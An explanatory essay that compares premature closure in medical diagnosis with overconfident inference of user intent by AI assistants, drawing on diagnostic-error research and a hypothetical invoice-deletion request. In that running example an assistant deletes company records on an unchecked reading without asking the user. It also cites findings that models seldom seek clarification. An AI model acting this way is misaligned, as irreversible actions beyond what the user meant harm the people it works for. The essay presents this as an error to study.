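# Premature Closure in Medical Diagnosis as a Model for Overconfident Inference of User Intent

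## Diagnosing a disease and inferring what a user wants

Premature closure is an error in medical diagnosis in which a clinician accepts one explanation of a patient's illness and, before checking it adequately, stops considering reasonable alternatives. An artificial intelligence (AI) assistant can make a similar error in intent inference, the task of working out what a person is trying to achieve from what that person says or does. The assistant, which is built on a language model, a program that produces text and can often operate other software, may settle on one meaning of a request and act on it, even though that meaning is wrong.

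Diagnosing a disease and inferring what a user wants both start from incomplete evidence that fits several explanations, and both end in an action that can do harm if the chosen explanation is wrong. Medicine has studied this problem for longer. The review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* traces that work to the 1970s, when researchers watched physicians and students think aloud while they dealt with simulated patients. One large difference between the tasks is that a user usually knows what they want and could say so if the assistant asked, while a patient can rarely name the disease.

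### From findings to a working diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes the usual course of a diagnosis. The clinician gathers information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. The clinician then forms a working diagnosis, which at first is usually a list of diseases that could explain the findings, called the differential diagnosis. New information shortens the list. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician verifies the leading diagnosis by asking whether it explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single disease is enough. A symptom or test result that the leading diagnosis does not explain is called an unexplained finding, and it gives the clinician a reason to gather more information.

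In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, a review of medical education research, Elstein and Schwarz (2002) report that physicians facing a difficult case generate a limited number of hypotheses early on, then look for the further findings each one predicts. In familiar cases, experienced physicians often skip this procedure and recognise the pattern. Students also test hypotheses, but according to the review, experts start with better ones.

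Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues (2016), in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, followed 11 residents, doctors still in training, through 55 real cases in the emergency department of the University Hospital Zurich. On average, a case involved 3.2 suspected diagnoses and 7.9 pieces of information. One patient was an 18-year-old man with four days of fever and abdominal pain. His age, the pain and his flu-like symptoms led the resident to suspect viral gastroenteritis ("quite probable") and a lung infection ("probable"). Fifteen more pieces of information followed. One was that his hands and feet had been cold a couple of days earlier, which led the resident to consider a vascular problem ("thinkable") and later exclude it. After the laboratory analysis, the resident also ruled out the lung infection, settled on gastroenteritis and began treatment.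 The residents rated their confidence at the end, usually after the patient had left, so these records are partly reconstructions, but they still show that a working doctor considers only a few diagnoses at a time.

Probability theory supplies a standard for how far each finding should move the clinician's opinion. Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds of a disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the finding occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it:

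odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A disease with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. Elstein and Schwarz think only a minority of clinicians reason this way in daily practice. Researchers can still use Bayes' rule to identify whether an error in an opinion comes from the starting probability or the estimated likelihood ratio of a finding.

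Clinicians treat patients without waiting for certainty. The National Academies committee says they should weigh how sure they are, the potential benefits and harms of treatment, and the drawbacks of further investigation, including delay. A doctor may prescribe antibiotics after a tick bite without a firm diagnosis because the drug carries less risk than the disease. Doctors can therefore act on a working diagnosis without closing on it, as long as they keep watching for signs of another disease.

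### From a request to an action

Suppose that an AI assistant can read, move and delete files on a company's shared drive, and a user writes, "Clear the March invoices out of the shared folder before the auditors arrive, but keep the index up to date." The assistant considers two candidate readings, or possible interpretations of the request. The user may want it to delete the invoices to tidy up (reading A) or may want to hide the records from the auditors (reading B). Both readings are wrong, because the user wants the assistant to move the files to the auditors' own folder.

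The remark about the index fits neither A nor B. Someone who deletes old invoices as clutter has little use for a current index of them, and someone who is hiding records would hardly ask for an accurate list of what exists and where. A person who moves files to another folder does need the index to show the new location. So the remark is an unexplained finding, like a laboratory result that the leading diagnosis does not predict. An assistant that favours A can easily explain it away as a request to remove the deleted files from the index. Elstein and Schwarz report that clinicians also sometimes simplify a problem by interpreting every finding as consistent with one hypothesis, or forget the facts that do not fit it.

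The words of the request, the contents of the folder and whatever the assistant knows about the user's job correspond to a doctor's findings. Opening the index, looking for a folder that belongs to the auditors and asking the user a question correspond to tests, and all of them take little effort. The assistant's action corresponds to treatment. Like treatments, actions differ in risk, and the assistant can reverse a move but perhaps not a deletion. The National Academies committee considers verification particularly important before invasive or risky procedures, and the same reasoning applies to deleting a company's financial records.

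*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, in similar terms. An agent repeatedly decides whether to act, gather evidence, verify results or seek help, and each decision affects what it can observe and repair later. Earlier research that the paper reviews suggests that language models often gather too little of the available evidence. In one comparison, models were about a third as likely as people to ask for clarification. Hu and colleagues interpret this as models overestimating how likely they are to have understood the user's intent. When a question is ambiguous, such as what book to read next, models tend to default to a single interpretation.

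A language model doesn't have to write out a list of the possible interpretations of a request. Sometimes the text it produces before acting mentions interpretations A and B. When it doesn't, researchers can give the model the same request many times and see which interpretations appear in its answers, but this only estimates the list.

### Premature closure and its neighbours

Writers on diagnosis agree that premature closure means stopping too early, but they differ over what the clinician leaves undone. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, define it as the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, emphasize that the clinician accepts a result before fully verifying it. These faults usually occur together, but a doctor can run every test that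 bears on one disease and never think of a second. A definition needs both the neglected alternatives and the inadequate check, because a clinician who has checked a diagnosis properly is entitled to stop.

Premature closure is similar to several other errors, and one case can show how they differ. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a clinician who mistakes an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, for a heart attack. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the early findings that suggested a heart attack and adjusting too little when later ones conflict. Confirmation bias is seeking out or believing mainly the evidence that favours a heart attack. Search satisficing, as the review *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* uses the term, is finding one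 diagnosis and missing another that is also present. Premature closure is treating the heart attack as established and no longer considering a dissection or anything else.

In practice, anchoring and premature closure overlap. In the pilot study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, clinicians who anchored were also more prone to premature closure and slower to reach the correct diagnosis. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer for clinicians, defines the two separately in its text but combines them in its list of biases. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) argue that premature closure is not a bias. They propose that misleading information makes physicians overconfident in an early hypothesis, and that this overconfidence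 leads to premature closure. They also note that researchers have usually inferred premature closure rather than measured it.

Confidence matters for AI systems too. A reasoner is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 70% of the cases in which it states 70% confidence. Hu and colleagues apply this idea to language models that make premature diagnoses, and describe two separate possible faults. A model may be overconfident in a wrong diagnosis, or it may fail to recognise that it would do better to abstain, by saying that no answer fits, asking a question or passing the case to someone else. A model can state low confidence and still answer because its decision policy favours answering. An assistant that deletes the invoices may therefore have rated reading A as no better than a guess.

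### What the study of known errors found

Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists, the specialists in adult medicine. They found the cases through quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and classified the factors behind each error as system-related, such as inefficient processes and poor communication, or cognitive, such as misjudging the importance of a finding.

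Seven cases involved only no-fault errors. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 factors, nearly six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of cases and system-related factors to 65%, which implies that both contributed to about 46 of the 100. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, though Al Essa and colleagues think a lack of knowledge is why physicians are open to misleading information.

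The collection included only errors that had already been discovered, so its figures cannot measure how often clinicians close early and turn out to be right. Three years earlier, Elstein and Schwarz had warned that nobody had established how common these reasoning errors are, and they thought expert reasoning was very likely to be right in most cases.

The reviewers also knew how each case had ended when they classified it. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, point out that hindsight bias leads reviewers who know the outcome to overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested the effect of knowing the outcome by giving 37 physicians eight case workups each and asking them to mark, from a list, which cognitive biases were present. The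 outcome implied that the diagnosis had been correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported 1.75 biases on average when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on whether individual biases were present ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

Hindsight weakens the case for premature closure as the leading cause of diagnostic error, though it does not refute it. A reviewer who knows that the patient had an aortic dissection can easily see that the doctor stopped looking too soon, but might have called the same behaviour efficient if the patient had had a heart attack.

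### Stopping too soon, or never having the right candidate

The phrase "premature closure" can cover two failures that call for different remedies. Elstein and Schwarz write that many diagnostic problems are so complex that the initial hypotheses do not include the correct solution. They also write that a clinician may commit to one hypothesis so quickly that it is hard to rethink the problem.

Sometimes the reasoner has already thought of the right explanation but stops too soon. This would be the case if the assistant had also considered moving the invoices to the auditors' folder, but deleted them because reading A seemed obvious. Checking the index would have given it evidence against A, and asking the user would have settled the matter. The assistant would have avoided the mistake by comparing the readings it already had a little longer.

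At other times the right explanation was never among the candidates. The invoice case, as it stands, is an example. However carefully the assistant compares A with B, it can only conclude A or B. Ruling out B may even make matters worse, because A looks certain once no other candidate is listed. The same could have happened with the young man in Zurich. If he had had appendicitis, tests chosen to separate gastroenteritis from a lung infection and a vascular problem would have reordered the resident's three suspicions without adding the right one, unless a result fitted none of them and made the resident reconsider.

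How much thinking again can help depends on the hypothesis space, the full set of explanations a reasoner is able to consider. This set is usually much larger than the few explanations the reasoner has in mind at any moment. A resident who knows about appendicitis but has not thought of it today still has it in the hypothesis space, while a rare disease the resident has never heard of lies outside. When the true explanation lies outside the hypothesis space, the problem is called misspecification. If an assistant that overlooked the auditors' folder would produce the right reading as soon as someone asked what else the request could mean, the reading was in its hypothesis space and the assistant had stopped too soon. If further thought would not produce that reading, the assistant's best course is to notice that the remark about the index remains unexplained and ask the user.

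Both failures leave a deletion in the log and no question to the user, just as both kinds of diagnostic error leave a wrong diagnosis in the chart and no further investigation. Zwaan and Singh accordingly say that it matters, in untangling an error, whether the ultimate diagnosis was in the initial differential. Counting premature closures does not reveal this, because a clinician who dropped the right diagnosis and one who never thought of it both stopped considering alternatives.

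## The view that reasoners stop looking too soon

Emergency physician Pat Croskerry, family doctor John Ely, and Mark Graber, the internist who led the study of 100 errors, trace most missed diagnoses to how doctors think. They think the doctor usually knows about the right disease but either dismissed it too early or never considered it, so a deliberate check at the right moment could bring it to mind. Jerome Groopman, a Harvard physician, brought this view to a wide public in his 2007 book *How Doctors Think*. In PBS NewsHour's *Doctor Explores Decision Making and Diagnoses*, he said of misdiagnosis that "the roots are in errors in thinking".

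Doctors' own accounts of their mistakes give this view some support. Ely, Kaldjian and D'Alessandro (2012), in *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care*, asked 600 doctors in Iowa to describe one important missed or delayed diagnosis, and 202 replied. The diseases they commonly missed included cancer, coronary artery disease and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), which every doctor learns about. Of the 202 doctors, 166 confirmed that they had not considered the final diagnosis at first. In 142 cases the doctor started with a common, benign explanation and the patient turned out to have an uncommon, serious disease. The survey shows that doctors sometimes fail to think of diseases they know well, but it can't show how large a share of all errors these failures make up, because the questionnaire asked particularly for diagnoses that "did not cross your mind".

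### Fast and slow thinking

*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) explains such lapses with a psychological theory that divides thinking into fast and slow. Fast thinking is automatic, largely unconscious and reliant on mental shortcuts. Slow thinking is deliberate, follows rules and takes effort. By a rule of thumb among psychologists, people spend about 95% of their time thinking fast. People acquire skills as practice turns slow thinking into fast thinking. *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011), for example, compares an experienced doctor's neurological examination to driving a car.

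Fast thinking is usually right, but when it goes wrong, the doctor seldom notices, because the steps that led to the conclusion were unconscious. Croskerry and his co-authors give the example of a 55-year-old man who came to a walk-in clinic shortly before it closed. He had four days of constipation, pain in his lower back and abdomen, and tingling in his legs. He thought a laxative would help. The doctor examined him briefly, attributed the tenderness above his bladder to a need to urinate, and prescribed a stronger laxative. That night he could not pass urine, and emergency staff drained 1.2 litres from his bladder. He had cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine, and surgeons operated immediately. He recovered, but he could have permanently lost control of his bladder.

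Constipation does not make a patient's legs tingle, and the clinic doctor could have noticed this. But Croskerry and colleagues admit that nobody can tell from such a description whether the doctor was thinking fast or slowly. Most of the case reports that support their view have the same limitation.

Slow thinking can override a fast conclusion, and the authors regard this as the key step in correcting a bias. The doctor has to notice that the conclusion needs checking, hold it back while examining alternatives, and know what those alternatives are. Fast thinking can also override slow thinking, as when a doctor ignores a well-tested decision rule and follows a first impression. Slow thinking can cause errors too, for instance when someone carefully applies a bad rule, but the authors hold that only slow thinking can correct a bias once it has occurred. On this account, the doctor at the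 clinic had the knowledge but no prompt to use it, which is what a safeguard is meant to provide.

Experiments support this view better than case reports do. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) reports that doctors who deliberately reflected on their first diagnoses reached better ones in difficult cases. Reflection also counteracted availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind.

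Pilots began to use checklists routinely after a Boeing 299 bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot forgot to release the elevator locks. That pilot needed a reminder rather than more knowledge of aircraft. Ely and colleagues nevertheless worry that checklists may be a "bridge too far" for diagnosis. Pilots read theirs aloud at an obvious time, before take-off, and can see whether someone has carried out each item. Diagnosis is usually done silently by one person and can stretch over months, and it is hard to tell whether someone has finished a thought.

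### How a provisional diagnosis became certain

*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013), a commentary for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, discusses a previously healthy 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and difficulty finding words. His neurological examination was normal, but scans showed masses in his brain that suggested cancer or an infection. A biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting specialists in infectious disease, rheumatology and neurology, the team provisionally diagnosed vasculitis confined to the central nervous system and treated him with steroids and cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system. His symptoms improved and he went home.

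Newman-Toker thinks the decisions up to this point were largely reasonable. Vasculitis explained all the man's recent symptoms, and because it can lead to strokes, the team had good reason to treat it before they were sure.

Over the next month the man felt well, but repeated scans showed that the masses were progressing. The team slowly reduced the steroids because his symptoms had improved, and another scan showed further progression. Four months after his first visit, he returned disoriented and had trouble speaking and understanding speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. He had surgery and chemotherapy, then declined rapidly.

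A later review of the records found that vasculitis was a provisional diagnosis when the man left hospital but gradually came to be regarded as certain during his outpatient visits, both in the chart and in the doctors' minds. The scans from those months were evidence against it. Newman-Toker points to two failures of communication: the pathologist's uncertainty about the biopsy was not adequately conveyed to the doctors treating the man, and their uncertainty was not passed on in his later care.

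The team also seems to have given too much weight to his improvement. Doctors naturally treat a patient's response to a drug as a test of the diagnosis, but steroids relieve the symptoms of many conditions, including brain tumours with swelling around them. Bayes's theorem can show how little such a response should change the diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the biopsy vasculitis had a probability of 60% and a tumour 40%. If 80% of patients with vasculitis and 70% of patients with a tumour feel better on steroids, the likelihood ratio is about 1.14, and the improvement raises the probability of vasculitis only to 63%. If the masses grow in 20% of treated vasculitis patients and 80% of tumour patients, a scan that shows growth has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the probability of vasculitis from 63% to 30%.

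Newman-Toker adds that doctors tend to separate diagnosis from treatment. While diagnosing, they acknowledge that they may be wrong about the disease. Once they start treating, they take the diagnosis as given and are uncertain only about the therapy. A doctor who thinks this way can easily attribute growing masses to poorly controlled vasculitis.

The doctors should have reconsidered the diagnosis when a follow-up scan first showed growth, and they had another chance with the scan after the steroid reduction. Cancer had been one of the first suspicions, so they would not have needed a new idea. Reviews like this one are prone to hindsight bias, as Newman-Toker acknowledges, but the growth was visible on the scans at the time. An earlier diagnosis would probably not have saved the man, since more than 95% of patients with glioblastoma die within three years. But it could have spared him months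 of toxic treatment for the wrong disease and let him decide how to spend the time he had left.

### The safeguards and how they are meant to work

A general checklist contains questions about the doctor's reasoning that apply to any case. Ely and colleagues proposed one in 2011, which they had not yet formally tested. Doctors using it take their own history from the patient so that they don't just accept an earlier doctor's conclusion. They examine the patient, form hypotheses and test them. Then they pause to ask whether they were comprehensive, whether a bias affected their judgment and whether the diagnosis can wait.

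Ely and Graber (2016), in *Preventing Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care*, offer a later version with seven questions that identify risky situations. One is "Is there anything that doesn't fit or doesn't seem consistent with the diagnosis?" Others concern whether the doctor accepted the first diagnosis that came to mind and whether the patient arrived with a diagnosis that may be wrong. If an answer is worrying, the doctor should stop and read a content checklist, a list of specific diagnoses to consider for a given complaint. Their list for breathlessness starts with asthma and marks the diseases that doctors commonly miss. A content checklist gives doctors the names of diseases they might not have remembered when searching their memory with a general checklist.

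Ely used the breathlessness list with a resident who was treating a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease. Her wheezing had cleared after treatment, but she still felt short of breath. The list prompted them to test for blood clots, and a scan found some in her lungs. Ely and colleagues advise caution about this success because many other reviews of the lists either left the diagnosis unchanged or led to tests that found nothing.

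Groopman (2008), in *Why Doctors Make Mistakes*, offers three questions that patients and their families can ask to prompt doctors. The first, "What else could it be?", is for a doctor who has settled too quickly on a diagnosis because it matches the first symptom or is the most familiar. In an interview with NPR Illinois (2007), Groopman suggested asking it when antacids fail to relieve what seems to be indigestion.

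The second question is "Could two things be going on to explain my symptoms?" Doctors learn in medical school to look for a single cause, and some stop searching once they find one problem. I.M. Matters (2011), a publication for internists, describes a patient with high blood calcium who had both myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, and overactive parathyroid glands. Either condition can raise calcium.

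With the third question, the patient asks whether anything in the history, the examination or the tests "seems not to fit with your working diagnosis". SkepDoc's *How the Medical Mind Works*, a review of Groopman's book, words it as "Is there anything that doesn't fit?" Groopman intends the question to counter the tendency to discount contradictory evidence. He describes an elderly woman who was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease because her memory was fading. Her internist blamed her mild anaemia on old age, but a vitamin B12 deficiency turned out to explain both problems, and injections restored her thinking.

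A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a clinician or team re-examines the working diagnosis. One technique that Ely and colleagues recommend for it is to imagine that the diagnosis has already proved wrong and to work out what everyone missed. The Child Health Patient Safety Organization's *Team Diagnostic Timeout Template*, written for children's hospitals, lists these triggers for a pause:

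- a transfer, particularly to a higher level of care
- a change in the level of care, for example because the patient is deteriorating
- a lack of improvement, or an unexpected departure from the plan
- abnormal findings that make no sense or could support a competing diagnosis
- a concern, such as a gut feeling or a parent's worry
- a diagnosis that the unit rarely sees or does not usually treat
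- uncertainty about the diagnosis, especially a high-risk one

The team then asks questions such as "What doesn't fit in our explanation of this problem?" and considers whether a different organ system could be causing the symptoms. Afterwards they reorder the list of problems, decide whether to run more tests or involve other people, and assess what would happen if they were wrong.

The Hospitalist's *PHM 2024 Session Recap*, a report from a conference on hospital care for children, describes a pause of about five minutes in which doctors and nurses gather to go through the evidence for and against the leading diagnosis. They don't do this while a patient is deteriorating rapidly. In one case, a patient diagnosed with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, was not improving as expected. The team paused, asked more about the patient's history, repeated the examination and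 diagnosed botulism in time to treat it. In another case, a question about a fast heart rate led only to extra fluids and closer monitoring.

Ruling out the worst case means excluding the most dangerous explanation of the symptoms before accepting a more likely but harmless one. This is a forcing function, a required step that prevents a particular mistake, like a cash machine that releases the money only after the customer has taken the card. Croskerry and colleagues describe a 19-year-old woman on birth control pills, which increase the risk of blood clots. A psychiatric hospital sent her to an emergency department to rule out pneumonia. The resident attributed her fast heart rate and breathing to anxiety. A chest X-ray showed no pneumonia, so the doctors agreed to send her back. She died while waiting for the transfer, and the autopsy found massive clots in her lungs. The doctors had ruled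 out pneumonia, as the referral asked, but missed a more dangerous condition. Croskerry and colleagues acknowledge that checking for the worst case every time can waste resources.

A provisional label keeps uncertainty visible in the record. Ely and colleagues suggest writing "not yet diagnosed" after the symptom, because they think discussion often stops once a patient has a diagnostic label. Newman-Toker doubts that this would have helped the man with the brain masses, since the biopsy seemed to have confirmed vasculitis and the man was already taking toxic drugs for it. He would rate the certainty of every diagnosis, from "speculative" (1–10%) through "possible" (26–50%) and "probable" (76–90%) to "confirmed" (above 99%). If the hospital had recorded the vasculitis as "possible", the outpatient doctors would have seen the doubt and needed a reason to raise the rating. Doctors could also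 improve their calibration by comparing their ratings with what happened to their patients.

In planned follow-up, the doctor tells the patient what is still uncertain and sets a time to look again. One doctor in the Iowa survey, who had missed a case of pneumonia, resolved to tell families which symptoms would not fit the diagnosis and to ask them to call if any appeared. This makes follow-up a test of the diagnosis. An appointment alone may not be enough. The man with the brain masses had regular scans, but his doctors did not treat the masses' growth as a reason to question the diagnosis.

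### Why an unexplained finding is a better trigger than doubt

Ely and colleagues point out that pilots may not skip their checklists even on a sunny day at a familiar airport. Few doctors would accept the same rule for every patient, so they need some way to decide when to stop and check. Ely and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is correct, which makes a doctor's own doubt an unreliable signal. Doubt is also weakest in the cases that most need a check, when the doctor has already settled on a diagnosis. Looking inward for signs of bias may not help much either, since Croskerry and colleagues note that biases also distort how people think about their own biases.

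An unexplained finding, such as growth on a scan, is in the record however confident the doctor feels, and a radiologist, a nurse or the patient can point to it. It also gives the doctor some idea of where to look, which a vague unease does not. For example, masses that keep growing despite drugs that suppress the immune system suggest a disease that those drugs do not control.

Ely and colleagues propose that doctors should take a time-out when a patient doesn't respond to the first treatment or makes a second emergency visit for the same problem. Newman-Toker thinks such red flags would not have changed this man's care. His symptoms responded to the first treatment, and he did not return to the emergency department until the cancer was advanced. But the growth on his scans conflicted with the diagnosis while he still felt well.

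Someone still has to recognise that a finding doesn't fit, and a doctor can often explain it away, as the internist did with the anaemia. It helps to write down in advance what the diagnosis predicts, for example that the masses should stop growing, and to check each new result against it. Doctors also can't pause for every abnormality, because many are unrelated to the illness. Pausing makes most sense when a finding would be rare if the diagnosis were right, or when a mistake would do serious harm. Gut feelings remain useful as an additional trigger, particularly those of a parent or nurse who has not settled on the diagnosis.

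In the invoice example, suppose the assistant favours reading A, in which the user wants the invoices deleted as clutter. If it asks itself only how sure it is, it may answer "very" and delete them. To find what doesn't fit, it has to go through the request phrase by phrase and judge how likely someone who wanted A would have been to write each one. "Clear the March invoices out of the shared folder" fits easily. "Before the auditors arrive" is plausible too, since people tidy up before visitors come, but "Keep the index up to date" doesn't fit.

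The assistant would not have found this problem by comparing reading A with reading B, that the user wants to hide the records. Suppose that under each reading, only 2% of users would mention the index. The likelihood ratio between the two readings is then 1, so the remark leaves the assistant's preference for A unchanged. If the assistant instead asks what doesn't fit, it can notice that 2% is low enough to suggest that both readings are wrong. It can then ask what sort of person would naturally add such a remark, and may think of a move to another folder. If it doesn't, it can ask the user.

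## The view that wrong conclusions come from missing knowledge and misleading evidence

Croskerry, Ely and Graber assume that a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early usually knows enough to avoid the mistake. Several medical reasoning researchers doubt this, including Geoff Norman of McMaster University and Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede of Erasmus University Rotterdam. The two camps overlap, since Mamede co-wrote the 2013 papers on debiasing with Croskerry. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, which come from a lack of access to the right knowledge rather than from faulty processing. On this view, a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis because the evidence supports it, or seems to support it to someone who doesn't know which findings matter most.

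On this view, "premature closure" describes how a doctor reached a wrong diagnosis but doesn't explain why. Doctors also stop considering alternatives when they are right, so stopping alone cannot explain the error. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, calls the term "a convenient label" for the process that leads to a wrong diagnosis.

### The same reasoning behind right and wrong diagnoses

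Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raised this objection in a 2017 editorial, "Premature closure? Not so fast". A reader's response, *Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), credits Dhaliwal with refuting the "hypothesis of special cause", the assumption that wrong conclusions must come from different thinking than right ones. The response traces the objection back more than a century, to Ernst Mach, an early contributor to psychology.

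Dhaliwal (2024), in *'This time is different'*, adds that expertise decides whether a mental shortcut helps or harms. An experienced doctor uses one well when noticing mottled skin early in a patient developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An inexperienced doctor who hears of night sweats and immediately favours tuberculosis is misusing a similar shortcut, which colleagues will call anchoring.

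Dhaliwal's 2017 editorial commented on an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, which showed that knowing the outcome changes how many biases physicians see in a case. The participants belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they had more reason than most doctors to know the biases, yet they agreed on which ones were present hardly more often than chance. If such doctors can't agree when they have a written case and a list of biases in front of them, a doctor in the middle of a shift is unlikely to spot a bias in their own thinking.

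The experiment is weaker evidence that premature closure doesn't happen, because the cases were deliberately ambiguous and one physician may have ticked "anchoring" where another ticked "premature closure" for the same fault. To find out whether it happens, researchers have to watch people while they diagnose.

### An experiment with a misleading finding

Al Essa and colleagues tried to do this with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. One described a 45-year-old lawyer who drank heavily and had persistent upper abdominal pain. He had spider-like blood vessels on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface, swollen ankles and shrunken testicles, which together suggest cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. His history also mentioned prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which was the misleading finding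 because it suggested that the cancer had returned.

The researchers prepared three versions of each case, with the misleading finding at the beginning, at the end or left out. Each student saw twelve different cases, four in each version. The history, the examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each. The researchers asked students to imagine a busy emergency room with many patients waiting. The instructions included the line "Try to work as quickly as possible; the first impression is often correct," along with a request not to compromise accuracy.

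Two experts gave each answer 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong. They also counted the wrong answers that matched the misleading finding, such as recurrent prostate cancer in the lawyer's case. The averages were:

| Position of the misleading finding | Accuracy | Errors matching the finding | Reading time (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
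| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |
| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |

The misleading finding lowered accuracy wherever it appeared. Students did worse when it came early than late, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in matching errors. Reading time fell significantly only when the finding came at the beginning, by 11%, or about eight seconds on a 150-word case.

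Al Essa and colleagues compared two predictions about how an early hypothesis affects students. Students should hurry through the rest of the case if the hypothesis makes them stop considering alternatives, but slow down if it leaves them with two competing diagnoses. The students sped up, and the researchers believe this is the first direct measurement of premature closure. They still blame the misleading information for the errors.

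The students averaged only 0.27 even on cases with no finding meant to mislead them. They had not yet begun their clinical training, so a lack of knowledge probably explains much of their low score.

### How a Bayesian reasoner would respond

Norman argues that the shift towards the wrong diagnosis need not involve any bias. The researchers know that the prostate operation is a distraction, but a student sees it as one more fact about the patient, and a perfectly rational reasoner would also take it into account.

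Suppose, with invented figures, that the rest of the lawyer's case gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of cirrhosis over cancer. Suppose also that a past operation for prostate cancer is four times as common in patients whose pain comes from cancer as in patients with cirrhosis. Bayes's theorem then gives:

3/1 × 1/4 = 3/4

If these are the only two possibilities, the probability of cirrhosis falls from 75% to 43%. A student who has to name a single diagnosis should now name cancer, and that answer will be wrong even though the student reasoned correctly.

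The order of the findings does not change this result. A student who starts with even odds and reads about the operation first moves to 1 to 4, and the other findings then bring the odds to 3 to 4. A student who reads about the operation last moves to 3 to 1 and then to the same 3 to 4. Norman reports that an AI model of Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case confirmed the argument. Norman concedes that a Bayesian reasoner would not show the difference between early and late findings, but considers that difference small.

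The same arithmetic shows why a knowledgeable doctor is harder to mislead. A doctor who knows how strongly spider-like vessels and an irregular liver point to cirrhosis might start from odds of 40 to 1 in its favor, and learning of the operation would lower them only to 10 to 1. A student who doesn't know what the signs mean learns little from them, and so bases the diagnosis on the cancer history, which anyone can understand. Both may judge the operation correctly and differ only in what they know about the rest of the case.

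Real doctors, however, depart from this ideal. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2014) gave 72 residents six simple and six complex cases to diagnose. In the complex cases, accuracy was 0.43 without a misleading finding, 0.36 with one near the end and 0.18 with one at the beginning. The early finding lowered accuracy significantly more than the late one, whereas the order of findings would not affect a reasoner who simply multiplied likelihood ratios.

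*Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* reports a trial with 55 residents in which some cases included added features that were typical of a disease but did not help distinguish it from the alternatives. Such features have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they should not affect the diagnosis, yet they raised the odds of a resident diagnosing the disease by a factor of 2.8.

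Norman's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. It is rational for students to shift somewhat towards the diagnosis that a misleading finding suggests, so the shift alone does not show bias. Evidence of bias has to come from the size of the shift, or from answers that change when only the order of the findings changes.

### What the shorter reading time adds

Norman's Bayesian reasoner doesn't explain why the students read faster, because the calculation gives the same final odds however quickly someone takes in the evidence. The shorter reading time suggests that an early misleading finding changed how the students handled the rest of the case, as well as what they concluded from it.

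The study by Al Essa and colleagues doesn't show that the students stopped considering alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have kept reading mainly to verify their first idea, which would be confirmation bias. A reader who already has a hypothesis may also find it easier to see how each new sentence fits. The researchers also point out that the instruction to work quickly could have increased the effect. Nobody yet knows whether the effect would appear without time pressure.

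The link between hurrying and error is also uncertain. When the misleading finding came at the end, matching errors rose from 0.13 to 0.30, but reading time did not fall significantly. When it came at the beginning, errors rose only slightly more, to 0.33. Most of the extra errors can therefore occur without a measurable speed-up. A proponent of premature closure could reply that a student who meets the misleading finding in the last lines has nothing left to hurry through, and closes by not going back. The experiment can't rule this out. The researchers also compared average times, so they did not establish that the cases a student rushed were the ones the student got wrong.

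### Knowledge that separates look-alike diseases

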